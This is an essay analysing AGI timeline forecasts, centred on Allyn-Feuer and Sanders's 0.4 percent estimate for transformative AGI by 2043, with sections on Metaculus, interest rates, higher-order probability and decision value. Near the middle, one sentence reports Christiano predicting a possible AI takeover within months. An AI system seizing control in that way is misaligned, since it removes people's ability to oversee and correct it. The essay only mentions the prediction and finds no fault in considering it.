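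The Metaculus median for general AI has moved a lot, in both directions. In October 2022 it was 2040. By February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030. In October 2025 it was June 2033, and in 2026 it returned to 2030. A forecast that moves by three years within eight months isn't a very firm guide to 2043, though all of these medians fall before then.

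Metaculus users have been too early as well as too late. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, down from 2042 a year earlier, for a weaker kind of general AI that can pass a mathematics exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. January 2026 passed without such a system, and by then the median on Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had moved to late 2027. Some of the delay may be because companies have little reason to build one system that does all the listed tasks.

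### The argument from interest rates

Bond investors risk money, unlike forecasters on a website, who risk little more than their reputation. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow relied on this difference in *AGI and the EMH*, the only essay on timing to win a prize in the contest ($50,000). (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within 30 years.

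Their evidence is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. If people expect AI to make them far richer, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow now. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they have no reason to save. Either way, borrowers would have to offer more to attract lenders, so long-term real rates should rise. In early 2023 those rates were low.

A simplified calculation shows how much the argument can prove. Suppose a loan comes due in T years, and the repayment will be worth nothing to the lender if transformative AI arrives first, because by then the lender is either fabulously rich or dead. If the chance of that is p, the lender gets something useful in only 1 − p of cases, and needs an extra annual return x to make up for it:

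e^(xT) × (1 − p) = 1, so x = −ln(1 − p) / T

For a 20-year loan made in 2023, a 45 percent chance of transformative AI adds 3.0 percentage points to the interest rate. A 10 percent chance adds 0.5 points, and a 0.4 percent chance adds 0.02. Long-term inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 1.5 percent in early 2023. That yield is hard to reconcile with investors believing the highest of the judges' estimates, but it fits the lowest almost as well as it fits Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, because interest rates often move by half a point for ordinary reasons.

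The argument also depends on investors having thought about AI, and in early 2023 most of them probably hadn't. An investor who had could profit only by waiting a long time for everyone else to agree. Expecting AI also may not make people save less. Someone who expects to lose their job to a machine in ten years might save more to buy shares in AI companies, which would push rates down. The low rates of 2023 are therefore some evidence that belief in early AGI was not widespread, but much weaker evidence that AGI will not arrive early. Schukraft noted that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning essays.

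### A 0.1 percent forecast without a chain

An October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum reached a very low number without multiplying steps. It put the chance of AGI by 2032 at significantly less than 0.1 percent, which the writer compared to the chance that Jill Stein of the Green Party will win the US presidency in 2028. The writer was more than 95 percent confident of being right. The post defined AGI as a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, including learning from as few examples.

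The post gave several reasons. Famous predictions had failed, including Hinton's about radiologists, many about self-driving cars, and Amodei's in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Benchmarks reward memorization and include only problems that a computer can mark. Companies had gained little from AI, and in a METR experiment, programmers were 19 percent slower with it. Language models were running short of training data, and the writer thought they would never become AGI anyway. Somebody would therefore have to discover a new kind of AI and turn it into a working AGI within seven years.

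The longest exchange was about that last point. A critic who agreed that language models won't become AGI still thought the number reflected far too much confidence. The critic argued that a description of 2025's language models would have sounded absurd in 2018, so seven years can be enough to turn an obscure idea into a world-changing product. The critic added that the right idea may have been published years ago without anyone noticing. The critic would start from roughly even odds that seven years is enough, and said that an estimate of "less than 20 percent" would hardly have been worth disputing.

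The writer offered other comparisons, such as the 41 years between an early version of the standard training method for neural networks and its breakthrough in image recognition, but admitted that the judgement was mainly an intuition. That's a weak basis for a forecast of 0.1 percent, and the writer's stated confidence doesn't support it either. If there is a 5 percent chance that the writer is wrong, and AGI by 2032 is 10 percent likely in that case, the total probability is at least 0.5 percent, five times the forecast.

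Others objected to the definition. They argued that an AI could take over a great deal of work even if it needed far more examples than a person does, because it would be much faster and cheaper, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. One commenter predicted that within two years AI would read the mathematical literature, translate it into a form computers can check, and combine old results to solve open problems. The writer replied that AI was only helping mathematicians search.

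About a year later, the post's examples have aged very unevenly:

- **Radiology and coding.** AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks well-known predictions, still marks both Hinton's and Amodei's as missed. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 came true, the olympiad gold medal. But the site chooses the loudest predictions, and those are likely to be the boldest.
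- **Puzzles.** The writer pointed out that AI scored below 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. Metaculus users now expect a top score of about 96 percent by the end of 2026.
- **Discoveries.** The writer said that language models had never produced a new scientific insight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and that it seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in the field.

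The forecast can still come true, since 2032 is years away and no AI yet learns from as few examples as a person. But a probability below 0.1 percent is justified only if the reasons behind it are almost certainly right, and two of the clearest tests in the post came out against the forecast within a year.

### How forecasts have moved since 2023

The table converts the main forecasts to a common date, 2043. Most of the figures are linear interpolations between published years, so they are only approximate.

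| Forecast | Made in | What must exist | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2021 | AI for nearly any cognitive task, at human cost | 9–10% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AGI, as judged by Bostrom | 14% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | AGI, as judged by Bostrom | 31% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | Transformative AGI | 0.4% |
| Panel experts | 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | 27% |
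| Panel superforecasters | 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | 30–40% |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | AI that passes a set of tests | Over 75% |

Superforecasters changed their views the most. Their forecasts for AI's arrival were much later than the experts' in 2022 but slightly earlier by 2026. The questions and participants differed between those years, but some panel members answered the same question in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. Among them, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance in 2040 about twice as much as experts did, though most participants in both groups moved by less than one point on the ten-point scale.

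Todd, who is on the panel, compared its forecasts with 18 months of events and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, higher than most people's, but AI had scored 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

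Todd found that the leaders of AI companies came closest and were only a little too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can cite this gap between AI progress and its economic effects in support of their view. In their forum post, they expected "stunning advancements in AI over the next 20 years", but not cheap machines that do nearly everything.

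Christiano, the paper's best-known critic, has changed his forecast the most. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until AI is much safer. Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their forecasts that month should have done so months earlier.

None of the 2026 forecasts in the table is close to 1 percent, even after allowing for robots and chips. The closest support for such a figure is the superforecasters' estimate, from the winter of 2022–23, of a 3.8 percent chance of explosive growth by 2070. People who judge AI by economic growth may still hold similar views, since growth has barely changed even though much else has. Nobody seems to have asked them again about the full combination of cheap labour, robots and mass deployment by 2043.

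Neither Allyn-Feuer nor Sanders appears to have published a new number. Sanders later wrote about a study that brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. He was one of two specialists in the sceptical group, which was made up mostly of superforecasters. Many hours of research and debate barely changed the sceptics' minds. Sanders thought this was somewhat informative even though the organisers had picked them for their scepticism, because a closer look could have exposed flaws in their reasoning and raised their estimates by a few points.

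## Does a final figure below 1 percent mean anything?

None of the other forecasts comes close to 0.4 percent, and some readers doubted that ten rough guesses could support so small a number. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked whether the model's error was higher than 1 percent. Sanders asked what the error was, how to fix it, and how much the fix would change the forecast. Someone replied that the question was about the margin of error. Another commenter said the margin must be huge, because people admit to wide uncertainty in cost-effectiveness estimates that have far fewer variables and far better evidence, and half-jokingly suggested a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 50 percent.

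Sanders answered that transformative AGI will either exist by 2043 or not, and that the 0.4 percent already reflects his uncertainty about which. It seemed to him that an interval around a probability required two kinds of probability, one that further information could reduce and one that it couldn't, and he didn't see what the second tier added. But he accepted that it makes sense to describe how far new information would move a probability.

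### Probabilities of probabilities

A commenter pointed out that artificial intelligence researchers had argued about this at length in the 1980s and 1990s. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, takes a position close to Sanders's in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl 2013), a paper from that debate that went online much later. He argues that ordinary probability theory can already express what people mean by a higher-order probability, which is a probability that some other probability has a certain value.

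He compares two coins. One is an ordinary coin, and the other comes from the basement of a crooked gambler. Suppose the second coin has an 80 percent chance of being fair, a 10 percent chance of landing heads 60 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance of landing heads 40 percent of the time. Its chance of heads on the next toss is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5

which is the same as for the ordinary coin. Anyone who has to bet on a single toss should treat the two coins alike. But most people feel less sure about the gambler's coin, and Pearl explains this feeling by what could change their minds. If they learned that the gambler had weighted the coin, they would move to 60 or 40 percent, whereas they can think of nothing likely that would move them far from 50 percent for the ordinary coin.

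In a more extreme example of his, a faulty machine makes coins, of which 49 percent have two heads, 49 percent have two tails and 2 percent are normal. The chance of heads is again 50 percent, but a single toss would make you nearly certain which kind of coin you have. If the coin lands once on each side, it must be normal, so the chance of heads is 50 percent and more tosses won't change that estimate.

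In judging how uncertain an estimate is, Pearl counts possible news about the causes of the event but not about its consequences. If a hidden bell rings whenever the coin lands heads, hearing it would raise anyone's estimate of heads to 100 percent, but the bell's existence doesn't make the original 50 percent more uncertain. Similarly, a newspaper in 2043 announcing transformative AGI would overturn the 0.4 percent forecast, but that possibility is no reason to call the forecast uncertain today. The discovery of a much cheaper way to run AI would count, because it would help cause the outcome.

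Henry Kyburg reaches a similar conclusion in *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), showing that a single joint distribution can always replace the two tiers. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) adds that the tiers invite a regress, because anyone who is unsure of a probability and puts a distribution over it can be just as unsure of that distribution, and has no obvious reason to stop at two tiers.

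So Sanders is right that the second tier isn't a separate kind of chance. But Pearl's account gives the commenters' question a clear meaning, which is how far the 0.4 percent would move if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders learned something they consider possible. For example, they give a 3.8 percent chance that the algorithm, learning and cost steps all succeed, and if all three did, their forecast would rise to about 10 percent.

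### What the joking interval implies

*The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) describes higher-order probabilities as conditional expectations. This limits any interval of this kind, because today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each is.

The interval of 0.1 to 50 percent fails this test if the central estimate is 0.4 percent. A 95 percent interval normally leaves a 2.5 percent chance that the right figure is above the upper end. Those cases alone would add at least 0.025 × 0.50, or 1.25 percentage points, to the average. If the figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 50 percent on a logarithmic scale, the average is 8 percent. Someone who believes that interval should therefore give a forecast several times higher than 0.4 percent.

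One way to judge how wide the interval should be is to move the probabilities of all ten steps by the same number of percentage points, keeping each between 0 and 100 percent.

| Change to every step | Total if all steps go up | Total if all steps go down |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.0% | 0.13% |
| 10 points | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| 20 points | 7.4% | 0% |
| 30 points | 20% | 0% |

Guesses like these could easily be off by five or ten points, so the final figure could plausibly be anywhere from well under 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent. For it to reach tens of percent, the estimate at every step would have to be about 30 points too low. That could happen if the same mistaken belief influenced all ten estimates.

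### Is 0.4 percent a confident claim?

Sanders told Christiano that the 0.4 percent total is small because its parts are so uncertain, even though such a low probability sounds very confident. In reply to the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy, he cited the 2043 paper's appendix "Why 0.4% might be less confident than it seems".

A very low probability can come from ignorance rather than confidence. Someone who knows nothing about how ten coins will land should give all heads a chance of 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 percent, which is lower than the 0.4 percent forecast. Giving all heads a 50 percent chance would require confidence about how the coins will land.

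But the person with the coins knows for certain that the outcome requires ten heads and that the coins don't influence each other. Without that knowledge, the low figure would have no basis. Even if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are modest about each step, their claim is bold because it requires confidence that they have chosen the right steps and allowed for the connections between them. The appendix's title is therefore a fair description of the ten numbers, though it gives too much credit to the way they are combined.

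### Uncertainty that all the steps share

One commenter argued that each added step makes the final figure less trustworthy because errors accumulate. The relative error does grow, but that alone is no reason to raise the forecast. If a forecaster's uncertainty about each step is independent of the rest, the average of the possible products equals the product of the average probabilities.

Shared uncertainty is different. For two steps whose probabilities p and q are themselves uncertain,

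average of (p × q) = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q

The covariance is positive when p and q tend to be high in the same cases. Suppose there are ten steps, and the forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has an average probability of 58 percent, the geometric mean of the ten steps in the 2043 paper.

| Each step in the easy world | Each step in the hard world | Chance of all ten |
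|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58% | 0.4% |
| 68% | 48% | 1.1% |
| 78% | 38% | 4.2% |
| 88% | 28% | 14% |

In the third row, the easy world gives 0.78^10, or 8.3 percent, and the hard world gives almost zero. Their average is 4.2 percent, ten times the result of multiplying the average probabilities of the steps, even though each step's average probability is the same in both calculations.

Sanders could fairly reply that good conditioning already accounts for this. Each success makes the easy world more likely, just as each stage Trump survived made him more likely to be a real contender. The correct conditional probabilities therefore rise from step to step and multiply to the same 4.2 percent. A further correction for shared uncertainty would then count it twice.

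Still, it's easier to describe how a world where transformative AI is easy to build differs from one where it's hard than to imagine nine steps succeeding in a row. A forecaster could list a few cases, such as a brain that needs 10^15 FLOPS or one that needs 10^20, or AI that speeds up research greatly or hardly at all, then estimate all ten steps within each case and average the resulting probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a similar method within the chip and power step, where it raised the probability from 29 to 46 percent, but not for the estimate as a whole.

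### If the argument itself is wrong

Even a forecaster who has handled all of this well may have made a mistake they don't know about. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this problem for disasters that scientists calculate to be extremely unlikely. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report really gives, they argue, is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

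P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks excellent and has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million. The total is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

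Ord and colleagues cite some evidence of how common mistakes are. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

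*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same argument to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. It reports that Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 for the collider creating a disastrous black hole. The chance of a flaw in the reasoning behind such a figure must be far greater than that, however good the physics is.

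The 2043 forecast is a much less extreme case. If it had a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, and transformative AGI had a 20 percent chance in that event, the estimate would rise only from 0.4 percent to 0.6 percent. The argument matters here because the chance of a serious flaw is much higher than 1 percent. Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. The theory here is the chain rule, which is exact, and anyone can check the final multiplication. Nearly all the doubt is about the model, specifically whether each step is necessary and whether its probability is properly conditional on the earlier ones.

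If there is an 80 percent chance that the framework is sound, and the right forecast would be 20 percent if it isn't, the total is

0.80 × 0.004 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.0032 + 0.04 = 0.043

or about 4 percent. More than nine tenths of this comes from the second term, so the ten step probabilities hardly affect the answer any more. Halving all the doubt about algorithms or robots would matter less than a small change in how far one trusts the framework.

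The columns in this table use the lowest and highest of the judges' estimates, with 20 percent in between.

| Chance that the framework is sound | 10% if unsound | 20% if unsound | 45% if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% | 10% | 23% |

The paper's title puts the probability below 1 percent. To agree, a reader who would say 20 percent if they rejected the framework must be about 97 percent sure that it is sound, and one who would say 10 percent must be about 94 percent sure. That is a lot of trust in a new list of steps with no record of success, especially after Sanders conceded several points to his critics.

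For most forecasts, a flaw in the argument could as easily make the answer too high as too low. But Ord and colleagues point out that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. For the same reason, a forgotten step would change the 2043 forecast far less than an unnecessary one. Allowing for a flawed argument also lowers very high estimates. If the argument has an 80 percent chance of being sound and the fallback estimate is 20 percent, a forecast of 99 percent becomes 83 percent.

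Sanders's reply that the 0.4 percent already reflects his uncertainty is partly right. The paper allows for a lot of uncertainty within its steps, including those about robots and wars, and it covers a range of 10^16 to 10^25 FLOPS for the computing an AGI needs. Ord and colleagues agree that an argument can allow for errors in its parts. But it can't fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken, because that would take another argument about the first one. The 0.4 percent therefore leaves out uncertainty about whether multiplying ten steps was a good method.

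The 20 percent figure is the weak point of the calculation. It should be the probability a reader would give transformative AI, under the same strict definition, after learning only that the framework had failed. The 2026 expert panel's answers, with an allowance for robots, chips and power, came to about 7.5 percent. If that replaces the 20 percent, an 80 percent chance that the framework is sound gives 1.8 percent instead of 4.3. To avoid counting the same doubt twice, someone who has already raised the probability of the cost step because the brain figure looks wrong should put less probability on an unsound framework than someone who hasn't.

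A second, independent argument that reaches the same answer can reduce this kind of doubt. The 2043 forecast has no such second argument. The other methods people have tried give considerably higher figures, which makes the framework less likely to be sound.

### How could anyone test the figure?

If transformative AGI has not arrived by 2043, that will be only weak evidence for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4 percent forecast. Suppose a rival forecaster gives it a 20 percent chance of arriving by then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of non-arrival at 99.6 percent and the rival puts it at 80 percent, so non-arrival would favour the 0.4 percent forecast by 0.996/0.80, or about 1.25 to 1. An observer who had thought the two forecasts equally credible would then give the 0.4 percent forecast about a 55 percent chance of being the better one. If transformative AGI does arrive by 2043,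 the evidence would favour the rival by 0.20/0.004, or 50 to 1, and the observer would give the 0.4 percent forecast only about a 2 percent chance.

The last column below shows how many similar but independent forecasts would all have to end in "no" before the evidence favoured the 0.4 percent forecaster by 20 to 1.

| Rival forecast | Support for 0.4% if it doesn't arrive | Support for the rival if it does | Cases needed for 20 to 1 |
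|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.006 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | About 500 |
| 3% | 1.03 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 | About 110 |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 30 |
| 20% | 1.25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 14 |
| 45% | 1.8 to 1 | 113 to 1 | 5 or 6 |

The difference between 0.4 and 1 percent cannot be tested against outcomes in practice, because no one will ever have 500 independent cases of transformative AGI, or even 14. The difference still has a meaning, since a person could accept a bet at one price and refuse it at the other.

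We can learn something about the forecast before 2043 because today's probability should equal the average of the forecaster's possible later probabilities. Suppose a forecaster's estimate is 0.4 percent now and rises to 4 percent at some point in a share f of possible futures. Those futures contribute f × 4 percent to the average. That contribution can't exceed 0.4 percent, so f is at most 10 percent. By the same reasoning, the chance of the estimate ever rising to 20 percent is at most 2 percent.

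This means the forecast can be tested before 2043. The original estimate implied at most a one in ten chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would now give an estimate of 4 percent. A rise to 1.2 percent, roughly what a more plausible cost step produces on its own, would be unremarkable, because the limit for a tripling is one in three. The test works only if they update honestly and keep the same definition, and failing it would show that the original number was too low, not that transformative AGI is coming.

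Forecasts of the separate steps are also easier to test than their product. The paper gives the algorithm step 60 percent. If a reader gives it 90 percent and the algorithms don't exist by 2043, the evidence will favour the paper's estimate by 0.40/0.10, or 4 to 1. That is more than three times as strong as the evidence from the absence of AGI in the example above.

### Which differences matter for a decision?

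*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people can't refuse to use such numbers when they have to make a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned NASA before the fatal launch in 1986. Decisions about risk often depend on rough and disputed probabilities that experts have drawn from qualitative evidence.

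How precise the probability needs to be depends on the decision. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the event, multiplied by what the precaution would save if the event happened, is greater than its cost. The saving must be at least 250 times the cost at a probability of 0.4 percent, about 33 times at 3 percent, 3.3 times at 30 percent and 1.7 times at 60 percent. Raising the probability from 0.4 to 3 percent therefore changes the decision only for precautions that would save between 33 and 250 times what they cost. Most everyday plans, such as choosing a career or a pension, are not in that range, so someone who is 97 percent sure that transformative AGI won't arrive by 2043 will probably make the same plans as someone who is 99.6 percent sure.

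Very large stakes are an exception. If the possible loss is great enough, both 0.4 and 3 percent may justify a precaution, but the difference still affects how much to spend. A foundation choosing between AI and pandemics might care a great deal whether a risk is seven times larger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the worry that such reasoning lets anyone block anything by claiming a big enough disaster, however improbable. It answers that the worry doesn't apply to AI, because people claim probabilities of disaster that are very far from tiny. In any case, a foundation worried about disaster would need a forecast of dangerous AI rather than cheap AI.

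How firm a probability is matters when people can learn more before acting on it. The commenter gave this as the reason to track second-order uncertainty, and it answers Sanders's question about what a second tier adds. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would save $20 billion if transformative AGI arrived by 2043. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of arrival by then is above 5 percent. An adviser who is 80 percent confident in the ten-step framework's 0.4 percent forecast, and would otherwise say 20 percent, would forecast 4.3 percent overall and advise against spending the money.

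Suppose a study could establish whether the framework is sound. There is a 20 percent chance that it isn't, in which case the preparations would bring an expected net gain of 0.20 × $20 billion − $1 billion, or $3 billion. The study is therefore worth up to 0.20 × $3 billion, or $600 million. It would be worth nothing to an adviser whose 4.3 percent was as firm as the probability for Pearl's ordinary coin, because no result would change the advice. Both advisers should make the same bet today because they have the same probability, but only the one who is unsure about the framework should pay for the study.

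Ngo conceded that many people would see "less than 1 percent" and "around 3 percent" as quite different claims, and his own rerailment model showed how easily one becomes the other, but the difference didn't matter much to him. He cared whether the figure was 3, 30 or 60 percent, and he thought that would depend mainly on the five technology steps rather than on wars, bans or lucky breakthroughs. He is right for anyone who starts near 1 percent, since removing every derailment raises the paper's forecast only from 0.4 to 1.1 percent. But for someone who gives the technology an 80 percent chance, the paper's derailment figures would lower the total to 30 percent, a difference he does care about.
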